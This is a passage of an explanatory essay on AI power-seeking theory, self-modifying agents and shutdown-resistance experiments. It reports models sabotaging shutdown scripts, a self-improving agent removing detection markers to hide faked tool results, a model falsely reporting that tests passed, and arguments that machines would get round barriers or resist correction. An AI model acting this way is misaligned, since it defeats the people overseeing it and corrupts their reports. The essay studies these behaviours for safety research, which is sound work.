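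An action that leads to more power isn't always optimal for more objectives. In one small environment, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going northeast leads to a state with a power of 2/3. Yet with randomly drawn rewards, going northeast is optimal for two objectives in three. This can happen because power measures how well the agent could do on average, while counting objectives ignores how much better one route is than the other.

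### What the proofs assume and what later work changed

The proofs cover agents that always act optimally in a fully observable environment with a finite number of states. The result about avoiding shutdown also requires that the agent care only about the long run, but the results about keeping options open hold however patient the agent is. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal, that most real tasks involve some hidden information, and that designers try to pick a good objective rather than an arbitrary one. They state that their results do not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power. Their suggestion that such machines would accumulate resources at the expense of others is a conjecture.

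*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimal behaviour. It requires only that a way of making decisions is retargetable. Roughly, this means that whenever it leads to shutdown, some systematic change to its settings, such as swapping two rewards, would make it lead elsewhere. If n different swaps do this without ever producing the same settings twice, at least n times as many settings lead away from shutdown as towards it. With four end states, n is 3, because the off state can swap its reward with any of the other three. Making these swaps in each of the six arrangements of rewards that favour being off produces the other 18. An agent that picks its end state at random still counts as retargetable, but one that shuts down whatever its settings are does not.

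The result also depends on what the settings control, so the same mathematics can predict survival or death. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible actions. Suppose that at the start, climbing down a ladder is safe and the other four actions are fatal. If the settings attach rewards to the actions themselves, most settings lead the player to choose a fatal action. If they attach rewards to what happens much later, most settings favour the ladder, because a living player can reach far more outcomes.

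The system must also be capable enough to reach the alternatives. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the game's first room, whatever rewards it is given. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power, but they call part of this reasoning speculation.

By then Turner doubted that rewards describe the goals of trained agents. Turner and Tadepalli cite his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which argues that rewards reshape an agent during training but don't ensure that it will try to maximise reward in new situations. This argument makes the original theorem less relevant to trained systems, because the theorem counts objectives that an agent maximises, and a trained system may not maximise any.

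Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to connect the theorem to training. They considered every goal for which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. More than one goal can meet this condition. For example, researchers had trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the coin always lay at the end of the level, so its behaviour fitted the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

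Training puts no limit on the rewards of states the agent never visited, so swapping two of those rewards produces another goal that fits the training just as well. Suppose that in a new situation the agent can shut down, and its goal makes that the best choice. Swapping the reward for shutting down with that of another unvisited state, one the agent can return to, changes the best choice. The agent could collect the original shutdown reward only once, but after the swap it can collect that reward repeatedly by staying on. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown, leaving ties aside, which is at least 90 percent when n is nine.

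Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks that goal at random from all those that fit.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No reward is negative.
- The agent gives enough weight to later rewards.
- From the new situation, the agent can't get back to any state it visited in training.

The proof's least plausible assumption is that the agent's goal is chosen at random. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal, but it was a simple one, closely related to what the agent had practised. The proof also requires shutdown to be a state that the agent never reached in training, so it doesn't cover a robot that practised shutting down on request. Engineers can easily include such practice.

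### Useful, pursued, or pursued to catastrophe

Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that fears of catastrophe need much more than these theorems provide. He separates three claims that people often treat as one:

- Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its own power.

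In his formal statement, Bostrom argues that since power would help agents, they will pursue it. Thorstad offers his own attitude to money as a counterexample. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people pursue some money, but far fewer rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

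The example works because Thorstad has those other values. The delivery robot's objective gives them no weight, so the robot would rob the bank if that helped it deliver more parcels. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), responds to the related objection that people seek power only because of their evolutionary history. His argument relies on power being useful to a system with a flawed objective, not on machines resembling people. But he also considers the possibility that developers will find it fairly easy to train the tendency away if they try.

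The disagreement is therefore largely about what training produces. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could strengthen the wrong goals. A system with ambitious goals that people don't share would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Good behaviour would earn it high rewards, which would reinforce the goals behind that behaviour. If this is right, good behaviour in training is weak evidence of good goals. But the argument assumes a system that already has such goals and can predict how its supervisors will react, and the theorems don't show that training will produce such a system.

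### Testing Thorstad's objections

Thorstad points out that avoiding shutdown is not the same as taking power away from people. In the usual argument for catastrophe, resistance to shutdown explains why people couldn't switch off a machine that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. The technical definition of power doesn't explain this either, because an agent could want more power in that sense to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

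This is correct, but resistance to shutdown can do harm even if the machine has no goal of controlling anyone. The designers of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation system, for example, needed to stop it halfway. If the system had prevented this, a temporary flaw would have become a lasting one. That is a good reason to care about the theorem, but it is far from showing that humanity as a whole would lose control.

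Thorstad also criticises the method of counting objectives. He imagines that designers replace the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does something like counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but never leave them. Suppose the designers replace the delivery robot's off state with 97 such states and keep its three other alternatives. By the earlier calculation, 97 in 100 objectives are now best achieved in Dreamland, whereas only one in four was best achieved by being off.

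If the counting argument is sound, designers can solve the problem by offering the robot enough sheep. Someone might answer that an intelligent agent would notice that the 97 states are nearly identical and value them alike. But then we can't predict much about what the agent will do by counting states, and the argument that it will avoid shutdown relied on that count.

A better reply is that objectives usually reward features of the world, such as delivered parcels, rather than individual states. The robot delivers no parcels in any of the 97 states, so dividing one state into 97 makes no difference. Turner and Tadepalli analyse such rewards, but in their example the guarantee is weaker. In Montezuma's Revenge, there are vastly more possible screens outside the first room than inside it. If each final screen has its own reward, the overwhelming majority of objectives favour leaving the room.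 If the reward depends only on which items the player has collected, the result guarantees only that at least as many objectives favour leaving as staying.

The Dreamland example doesn't weaken the simpler argument from expected loss. A robot that earns points for delivering parcels loses the same 40 points whether it spends the last four hours of its shift switched off or in Dreamland. That calculation uses the robot's actual objective, without counting other possible objectives.

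Thorstad's remaining objection is that we learn very little about an agent by rearranging its values. He gives helping an old lady across the street a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber. If he adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, the four numbers can be arranged in 24 ways, and a crime has the highest value in 18 of them. This doesn't mean that he had a 75 percent chance of becoming a criminal, because the values he got from his genes and upbringing are not a random arrangement, and neither are the values an agent gets from training.

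Krakovna and Kramar's theorem partly avoids this objection because it counts only goals that training hasn't ruled out. But it assumes the goal is chosen at random from those, so the objection still applies to every situation that training didn't cover. In CoinRun, an agent learned the wrong goal even though its trainers had rewarded the right behaviour, which is firmer support for the worry. That result justifies doubt about how a system will respond to its first shutdown order, but not a figure such as 90 percent. Thorstad expects such errors to become less likely as systems train on a wider range of situations.

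### What agents with random desires would choose

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also examined what superintelligent agents would do if nobody knew their desires. As Thorstad summarises the work, Gallow found that such agents may tend to keep their options open, but he doubts that this would lead them to disempower people. Disempowering people could remove options, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with. An agent that prefers to keep its options open also need not want to make them as secure as possible. The delivery robot might choose a road with two exits over a dead end without wanting to guard both exits. Gallow concludes that showing machines will seek power in a worrying sense requires stronger assumptions about what they are like and what they want.

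The definition of power can also make the thesis trivial. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without any drawback, then power is useful by definition, as Gallow notes in a passage quoted in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025). Tarsney, also a philosopher, looks for a version of the thesis that is both true and informative.

Tarsney considers an agent that maximises expected utility, with a utility function drawn at random. He assumes that the draw doesn't favour any outcome in advance or rule out any utility function, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He defines an agent as having more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. He proves that if one situation offers everything another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the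 first widens the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get there.

Survival fits this pattern fairly well. An agent that no longer exists can't influence anything. A surviving agent could usually produce the same result by doing nothing, so it has at least as many possibilities as one that doesn't survive.

Most real choices give an agent some possibilities and take away others, and Tarsney's theorem about such choices is a negative result. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one and makes the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves each of the others at 1/6.

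| Agent | Expected utility of option A | Expected utility of option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 | A |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | B |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. To predict which option a random agent will probably choose, we would have to know which kind of agent is more common. Tarsney proves that, as a result, no definition of power can both rank every pair of situations and predict what random agents will tend to choose.

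The ranking problem matters much less when an agent could obtain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Either agent in the table could then secure a utility of 1, the highest possible. Nearly absolute power would be almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may be of little use for predicting what agents will do if they have no good chance of gaining such power. In a world with many strong competitors, seeking power is risky and can require an agent to give up other things it values, such as a quiet life.

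An agent can have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. If several friends order a pizza and each would accept whatever toppings another suggests, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict becomes likely when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. A machine that defers to people could therefore have a great deal of power without taking any from them.

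Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he is unsure how hard it will be to give them good ones. He considers even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power more than enough to worry about. He thinks it would be most useful to know how likely such an agent is to seek power when it has only a limited chance of success and failure would leave it much worse off. Calculating that would require a realistic estimate of which goals its training is likely to produce.

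## What changes when the robot can rewrite itself

The goals that training gives a machine may not last if the machine can edit its own code. Whether they last depends on how it judges a change to itself. An agent that plans ahead can treat such a change like any other action, by predicting what will happen and scoring the prediction. The only objective it has for this is its present one, which leads to a simple rule:

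accept a change if the changed agent's expected score is higher than the unchanged agent's, with both scores measured by the present objective

Suppose the delivery robot expects to deliver 80 parcels a shift and its engineers offer it two patches. The first improves its route planner and would raise deliveries to 96. The second makes it care about pedestrians, so that it waits for them instead of forcing them to step aside, and would lower deliveries to 64. The robot accepts the first patch and rejects the second. The table also scores each version by the careful objective, which subtracts 5 points each time a pedestrian has to step aside.

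| Version of the robot | Parcels | Pedestrians forced aside | Score by present objective | Score by careful objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80 | 6 | 80 | 50 |
| Faster planner | 96 | 10 | 96 | 46 |
| Care for pedestrians | 64 | 0 | 64 | 64 |

The careful robot ranks first under the careful objective, but the unchanged robot decides using its current objective. If the engineers had installed the careful objective at the start, the same rule would have made the robot refuse to turn into either of the other two versions. The rule protects whichever objective is already in place, so a mistake in the first version is much harder to correct once the robot starts judging its own patches.

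The engineers could combine the two patches. If the effects multiply, the robot would deliver 64 × 1.2 = 76.8 parcels with the combined patch, and it would still refuse. If the planner were 30 percent faster, the robot would deliver 83.2, so it would accept. But a robot that can edit the patch would do better to delete the part about pedestrians and deliver 104.

### When the objective is the score itself

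The same rule has a very different result when a robot's objective is the number in its own score counter, as with the chess robot that could add to its own count of wins. The robot raises the counter directly and has no further reason to do the work the counter was meant to measure. This failure is called wireheading. Omohundro compares such a robot to laboratory rats with wires in their pleasure centres, which refused food and kept pressing the lever.

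*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out more exactly when an agent would change its own objective. In its example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug lets the agent type a command that replaces its objective with one that gives every situation the top score. Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it values the future, and the paper distinguishes three kinds of agent.

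Suppose the delivery robot could install such a patch, and the top score for a shift is 120. Suppose also that the robot would then sit in the depot, because everything it could do would score the same.

| Kind of agent | Value without the patch | Value with the patch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic: scores the future by whatever objective it will have then | 80 | 120 | Installs it |
| Ignorant: uses its present objective, but assumes its present policy will continue | 80 | 80 | Has no preference |
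| Realistic: uses its present objective and predicts how the patched robot will act | 80 | 0 | Refuses it |

The proof for the hedonistic agent is short. Each step scores between 0 and 1 and counts γ times as much as the step before, as in the definition of power. The highest possible total is therefore 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. An agent that gives itself a 1 at every step gets this total, so no way of playing chess can score higher. Everitt and colleagues think such an agent might care only about surviving to keep getting its scores, which could make it hard to stop, or it might not care whether anyone shuts it down. They don't say when to expect each outcome.

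The ignorant agent does not try to change itself but might do so by accident. Everitt and colleagues count it as self-modification when a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer. An agent that believes its actions affect only the outside world would have no reason to prefer a safe route if the two looked equally good otherwise.

The paper proves that every later policy the realistic agent adopts will do as well by the original objective as the original policy would have done, in the situations the agent actually reaches. A change that would make the agent act worse in a situation that could arise lowers its expected total, so the agent doesn't choose it. The same reasoning applies to each later change. The designers therefore don't have to penalise self-modification, which is useful because a penalty might also block harmless changes, such as code that runs faster.

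The theorem covers only changes to the agent's objective, not tampering with the information that the objective uses. A realistic chess agent that values its reward would leave its objective alone but could still rewrite the chessboard program to report a win every time. The robot with the score counter likewise keeps its objective and raises the counter, so the theorem doesn't make it safe in any useful sense. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each change will do.

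Everitt and colleagues list three ways in which a realistic agent can still go wrong. If its first objective contains a mistake, it will resist correction, much as it would resist being stopped. If its designers meant the objective to change as the agent learned more about what people want, it may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also stop exploring. Suppose the delivery robot has to try an unfamiliar street on one trip in 20 so it keeps learning about the town. If it expects to deliver fewer parcels because of those trips, it has a reason to delete the instruction, even if its beliefs about the streets are wrong.

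### Protecting the objective and getting past barriers

Omohundro had reached the main conclusion informally. In his 2008 lecture, he imagined an agent that loves books but acquires the goal of burning them, through a random error or an arsonist's suggestion. It would then work against everything it had valued, so it has a strong reason to guard its objective before that happens. He also expected such a system to write its objective down clearly, because engineers may leave it buried in a complicated algorithm, and future versions that modify themselves will need to know what to preserve.

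Omohundro allowed three exceptions, all of which arise because the objective is itself a physical thing stored in a machine:

- The objective may refer to its own stored value. A system that wants the objective stored inside it to read zero for as long as possible should change it to zero.
- Storing the objective may take a lot of memory, so the system might delete parts that it never expects to use.
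- Changing the objective may deter an enemy. A system could add a desire to retaliate, even at a cost to itself, and then show the enemy that it has done so.

He thought the first two were unlikely in practice and found the third more interesting. In that case, a system might deliberately make itself more dangerous because the change serves its original objective.

People might try to avoid all this by stopping the system from changing itself. Omohundro considered hiding its code behind barriers in the operating system, but argued that an intelligent machine would treat them as "problems to solve". He also considered giving it a sort of revulsion at editing its own code, but it could get round that by building other agents to do the work, or by adding a new layer of software on top of its original code and changing only that layer. He concluded that preventing self-improvement was hopeless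 and that designers should focus on making self-improving systems behave well.

The patch for the delivery robot's planner, which adds 16 parcels to every shift, helps explain why Omohundro was so pessimistic. If the robot loses a whole shift's work, or 80 parcels, getting past the barrier, the patch makes up the loss in five shifts, and every later shift is a net gain. As with the off switch, this calculation applies only if the robot cares about later shifts and can find a way through. Omohundro's argument explains why a capable, patient machine would have a motive to look for a way around a barrier, but it doesn't establish that every barrier has one.

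### How self-improving systems work now

*The Basic AI Drives* describes a machine that reasons about its own goals before it changes anything. Current systems mostly don't do this. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide current systems into two groups. Some retrain the underlying AI model, often on examples or feedback the model itself produced. Others change only the software around the model, including its instructions, memory and tools. The second approach is usually faster and easier to reverse.

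The rule for accepting a patch most closely resembles that of the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003. The machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Nobody can produce such proofs for most changes to a real AI system. A new tool for searching through code might help one language model and make another perform worse, and the practical way to find out is to try it.

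Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs with tests. Their system starts with one coding agent, built around a language model that never changes. The agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system then repeats a loop:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be picked, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
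2. The parent studies the records of its own attempts at test problems and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it goes into the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. It had learned, for example, to replace a single passage instead of a whole file, and to make several attempts and pick the best. When the researchers let only the original agent make changes, progress soon slowed. So the agents' improvements to themselves helped them make further improvements, at least over a run of about two weeks.

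The loop departs from the delivery robot's rule by keeping agents that score worse than their parents, and two of the best agent's ancestors were such agents. The agents also don't check whether a change serves their goals. A separate program, which the agents can't modify, produces the test scores that guide the search, picks the parents and maintains the archive. The researchers put the objective out of the agents' reach, so it stays the same without any agent having to protect it. Zhang and colleagues ran everything in isolated environments with time limits and found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour.

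The researchers did find cheating when they gave the system a different task. Its language model sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text without running the command. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. The researchers asked the system to develop agents that would stop doing this. To detect this, they had the software record a special marker whenever an agent really used a tool. If the marker turned up in the model's text, the model was imitating a tool it had not used. An agent could score up to 2 points, and the agents could not see the scoring code while they made changes.

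One agent scored 1.67 by honest means. Its line of agents had tried methods such as deleting invented tool results from the text. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two rounds of changes, but it did so by removing the markers that the check looked for, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could then go on inventing results undetected.

This resembles the robot raising its own counter, though it could happen without the robot wanting a high count. A comment in the altered code describes the change as a move to a more structured format, so it could have been ordinary tidying that accidentally stopped the check from working. Whether the change was deliberate or accidental, the loop would give the agent a perfect score and make it more likely to be chosen as a parent. The agents cheated more often when the researchers let them see the scoring code, which suggests that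 hiding the code helped but didn't solve the problem.

A test can mislead even if nobody tampers with it. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies an agent that accepts any change it can prove will immediately raise its utility on the evidence it has. Suppose the delivery robot has records of 20 trips that began at different times, and it fits a curve to them to predict from a trip's starting time whether it will be late. Each extra bend lets the curve match the past a little better. A polynomial of degree 19 can match any 20 results, even random ones, but may be useless for predicting trip 21.

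Wang and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, an agent that modifies itself keeps its guarantee of being able to learn only if there is a limit on the complexity of all the predictors its changes could produce. They propose accepting a change only if it improves results on separate data by a set margin and keeps the agent's complexity below a limit that depends on how much data it has. These conditions protect the robot's ability to learn, but they don't correct a bad objective.

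Ren and colleagues say self-improving agents are moving from research prototypes into actual use. The Darwin Gödel Machine still automates only a small part of AI research. Its agents could in principle rewrite the programs that train their language model, but Zhang and colleagues left that to future work, partly because training takes so much computing power.

### Stored permissions and changed rules

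Self-improvement can also remove a safeguard that no test covers. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment in which language models repeatedly edited small programs that must get permission before acting, for example before using a tool on someone's behalf. The models were instructed to produce cheaper programs that still obeyed every permission rule. The models doing the editing did not change.

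In the main experiment, a full permission check used 12 units, and checking whether the permission's version number had changed used 1. An obvious way to save units is to do the full check once, store the answer, and reuse it until the version number changes. This worked in all the initial tests. The researchers then changed the rules so that a permission could also depend on something else, such as another permission higher in a chain. Cancelling the higher permission now cancelled the lower one without changing the lower one's version number.

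The delivery robot could make the same mistake with a pass to an office building by recording that the pass is valid and then checking only whether the pass itself has changed. If the tenant who issued it loses the right to issue passes, the pass doesn't change, so the robot keeps entering the building.

Three models edited the programs for four rounds, producing 24 programs each. After the rules changed, 22 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 24 programs acted without permission. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to fail by not doing work they had permission to do. Qwen3 Coder's programs stayed correct, as did all the original programs, which made a full check every time.

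In a separate experiment where the rules stayed the same, every program version selected from GPT-5.6 Sol's edits was correct, while half of Qwen3 Coder's 66 runs ended with an unsafe program. GPT-5.6 Sol's good record under one set of rules therefore didn't predict what would happen under another.

The models easily repaired the failures when they continued editing the current programs with new tests to guide them. All 72 programs were correct by the tenth round. The failures lasted when the system chose which program to run from an archive, using scores from before the rules changed. In a longer experiment with parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system, old scores kept unsafe programs running in 22 of 48 full sequences of edits, even though all 22 archives contained a correct program. In one, the third program made kept its high score through 100 rounds of editing, although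 correct programs had existed since the ninth.

Zhang and colleagues tested several remedies, each against an otherwise identical process.

| Remedy | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|
| Test the stored programs again after the rules change | 22 of 48 histories unsafe | 0 of 48 unsafe |
| Return to the original program if the current one and all new versions fail | 0 of 14 failures made safe | 14 of 14 made safe |
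| Start each repair from the original program instead of the failed one | 14 of 42 still unsafe after six rounds | 1 of 42 still unsafe |

Retesting the stored programs worked less well on new combinations of events, but it still reduced the number of unsafe histories from 25 under the old scores to 3, out of 48. In the 72-program experiment, retesting only the program the system was about to edit left all 22 unsafe programs running, because the system chose which program to run in a separate step.

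The second remedy covers the case where the current program and every proposed replacement fail their tests. A system that keeps the current program by default will then go on running one known to be unsafe. Returning to the original helps only if the original is still correct. In another experiment, a new requirement made every existing program invalid, including the original, so the safe choice was to pause until the editing model produced one that passed. The third remedy made little difference for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which repaired nearly all the programs from either starting point.

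The same edits often saved resources and caused failures. In one set of 72 runs, 60 of the 61 edits that turned a safe program into an unsafe one also reduced its resource use. One program asked a simulated user for consent and then published four items, two of them after the user had withdrawn consent. The repaired version checked for consent before each item and published only the first two, but its resource use rose from 16 units to 50.

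Safe programs could still be more efficient than the originals. When the researchers ran the full set of tests from the first round, all 288 programs were correct at the end and used 43 percent fewer resources to run on average. With partial tests in the first three rounds, the average saving was 61 percent, but only 193 programs were correct. These figures leave out the resources used for testing, which exceed the savings unless each program does a lot of work before the next edit.

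The programs in this study were small, the researchers wrote the permission rules, and the tests were reliable within the conditions they covered. Zhang and colleagues also tried the process on agents that handle airline and retail customers and found no clear change. After a customer withdrew permission, the agents proposed an unauthorised action in 16 of 168 cases before being edited for efficiency and in 14 of 168 after six rounds of editing.

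## What happens when AI agents are told to stop

An agent told to stop loses all its permissions at once, including permission to finish its work. In the delivery robot's calculation, obeying such an order loses points. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether real AI agents, mostly language models doing short jobs on a computer, behave as if that loss mattered. The experiments measure shutdown resistance, which means an agent prevents, delays or ignores an instruction to stop, for any reason. Some agents clearly resist, but researchers disagree about why.

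### Maths problems and a shutdown warning

The best-known experiment comes from Palisade Research, which also ran the test of models cheating at chess. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) report more than 100,000 trials with 13 language models. Their first account of the work, *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (2025), describes the procedure. Each model had to solve a set of simple maths problems inside a simulated computer. Partway through, it received a message that the computer would shut down. The model could allow the shutdown and leave the remaining problems unsolved, or interfere with the shutdown program.

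OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of its first 100 runs. Nobody had told it to permit a shutdown, so it may have just been trying to finish its task. The researchers then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", but three OpenAI models still interfered in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time once they had the instruction, and Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never interfered, with or without it. A property that all language models share can't explain these differences.

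Critics pointed out that the models had received two conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that made finishing impossible. The researchers therefore wrote instructions that ranked the two. Telling models to accept the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task" reduced resistance, but OpenAI's coding model codex-mini still interfered in 47 percent of runs. The strictest version added that accepting the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, stricter wording mostly lowered resistance, but resistance from xAI's Grok 4 rose from 93 to 97 percent. Schlatter and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 96 to 98 percent for their highest rate, so it was not the result of chance in a few runs.

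Models were also consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user prompt. The developer of an application usually puts standing instructions in the system prompt, and the person using the application types the user prompt. OpenAI had trained its models to give the developer's instructions priority, which should have made them more obedient to the system prompt, and the researchers could not explain why the result was the opposite.

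They also changed the wording to test whether the models valued their own survival. Replacing "yourself" with "the machine" lowered resistance in o3 but not in the other models. Warning that the model would never run again raised resistance in every model they tested. A system that valued its own survival would behave this way, but so would one that treated the scene as fiction and played a character who doesn't want to die. The researchers thought the models had probably recognised the situation as fictional.

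When asked why they interfered, the models often admitted the sabotage and said they had needed to complete the task. But in one run a model claimed to have followed an instruction to override the shutdown, when it had been told to do the opposite. A model's later explanation may have little to do with what caused its behaviour, so these answers did not settle why the models interfered.

### Were the instructions ambiguous?

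Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment, run mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In this version, the computer would shut down when the model asked for its next problem. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage, but the DeepMind researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem immediately. Looking around the system first, or trying to hand in the answers early, counted as non-compliance.

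| Version of the experiment (1,000 runs each) | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

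The last version is the most informative because the model had nothing left to finish, but a goal of staying on would still have given it a reason to resist. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini each completed 500 runs of this version and also complied in all of them. The clearer instructions worked on both models too, even with the threat of replacement.

That result seems to conflict with Palisade's finding that models resisted more when told they would never run again. But Palisade compared its warning with a baseline instruction that left more doubt about which order took priority. A warning may influence which of two competing orders a model follows, but have no effect when the instructions make the priority clear.

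Some of the non-compliance came from confusion. Gemini sometimes took no action because it thought that was how to accept the shutdown, and the strict measure counted this as a failure, so the clearer instructions also explained that it should keep asking for problems. In other runs, Gemini suspected a puzzle. In 89 percent of the runs where it failed to comply after the advance instruction, it considered in its written reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. In the discussion of the post, one of the researchers compared this to an escape room. If a voice announces that taking the key will end the game, a player may reasonably assume that the voice is part of the game.

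Google DeepMind concluded that the experiment gave good evidence of accidents caused by unclear instructions and little evidence of models pursuing their own agenda, though it did not rule out a mild preference for staying on. Its researchers also tried Palisade's clearer instructions in their version of the experiment and found them less effective than DeepMind's own, so the two groups largely agree about what the models do.

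A participant in a one-week project at BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated both parts with Palisade's code, using o4-mini and 100 runs for each. With Palisade's instructions, the model resisted in about 15 percent of runs (95 percent interval, 8 to 22 percent), compared with 23.4 percent in Palisade's own test. With instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's, the model never resisted. The true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent after 0 cases in 100 runs, or about 0.3 percent after 0 in 1,000. If the rate were 0.3 percent, a company that stopped its agents a million times a year would see 3,000 cases of resistance.

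### Palisade's reply

Live Science reports that Palisade's researchers replied that ambiguity and survival behaviour "can't be the whole explanation". They thought the most likely cause was reinforcement learning, which may teach some models to put finishing a task ahead of following instructions carefully. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* also describes models that "go hard" at tasks. Grok 4's 97 percent result is the best evidence for this explanation, since a model could hardly misread an instruction that overrides all others. But Google DeepMind's researchers did not test Grok 4, so their wording might have worked on it too.

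During training, a program scores a reasoning model's answers at the end of each task. A commenter on *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* suspected that models later act as if they were still being scored, and tested this with new instructions that described the shutdown as a scoring rule. The model would earn points for solving problems, but once a shutdown notice arrived, it could earn points only if the shutdown took place. In 100 runs per model, codex-mini avoided shutdown once, and o3 and o4-mini never did. When the instructions also warned that the model would never run again, o4-mini avoided shutdown in 2 of 100 runs, and the other two never did.

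The commenter had adjusted the wording on o4-mini and codex-mini until it worked, which makes their results, though not o3's, look better than a fresh test might. A model with a strong wish to survive would not accept shutdown just because a scoring rule rewarded it, so the result fits eagerness to finish the task much better than a wish to survive.

Commenters on Google DeepMind's post disagreed about how reassuring this is. One distinguished an agent that resists because its current task requires it from an agent that wants to survive across tasks. A critic replied that Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on the second kind, because an agent could work out in each new task that stopping would prevent success, and resist. The first commenter answered that if people can set an agent's goal in words, they can also set limits in words and rank those limits above the goal.

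The critic doubted that this would work for long, because each instruction blocks only the behaviour it mentions. For example, telling an agent to accept shutdown might not stop it from reporting its user to the government. So the commenters disagreed partly about whether a general instruction would cover situations nobody had foreseen. The maths experiment didn't test this, because its designers knew which situation the instruction had to cover.

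### The robot dog

In February 2026, Palisade Research extended the experiment to a physical robot. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model had to patrol a room by controlling a robot dog, using the dog's camera to see and sending it movement commands. Pressing a large red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the robot down at its next action. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for instance by changing the part of the software that handled it.

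The AI resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. With only ten trials, the real robot's true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, so it may resist as often as the simulated one or much less. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made resistance less common but did not eliminate it in simulation.

A patrol has no final answer to hand in, so the model can't have been trying to submit its work before the deadline. But the order to patrol still conflicts with the shutdown, so the trial doesn't show that the model wanted to survive. The trial does expose an engineering mistake, which was to make the button work through software that the model could edit. If the button had cut the power directly, the model would have had no software to change.

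### Lessons from research on apes

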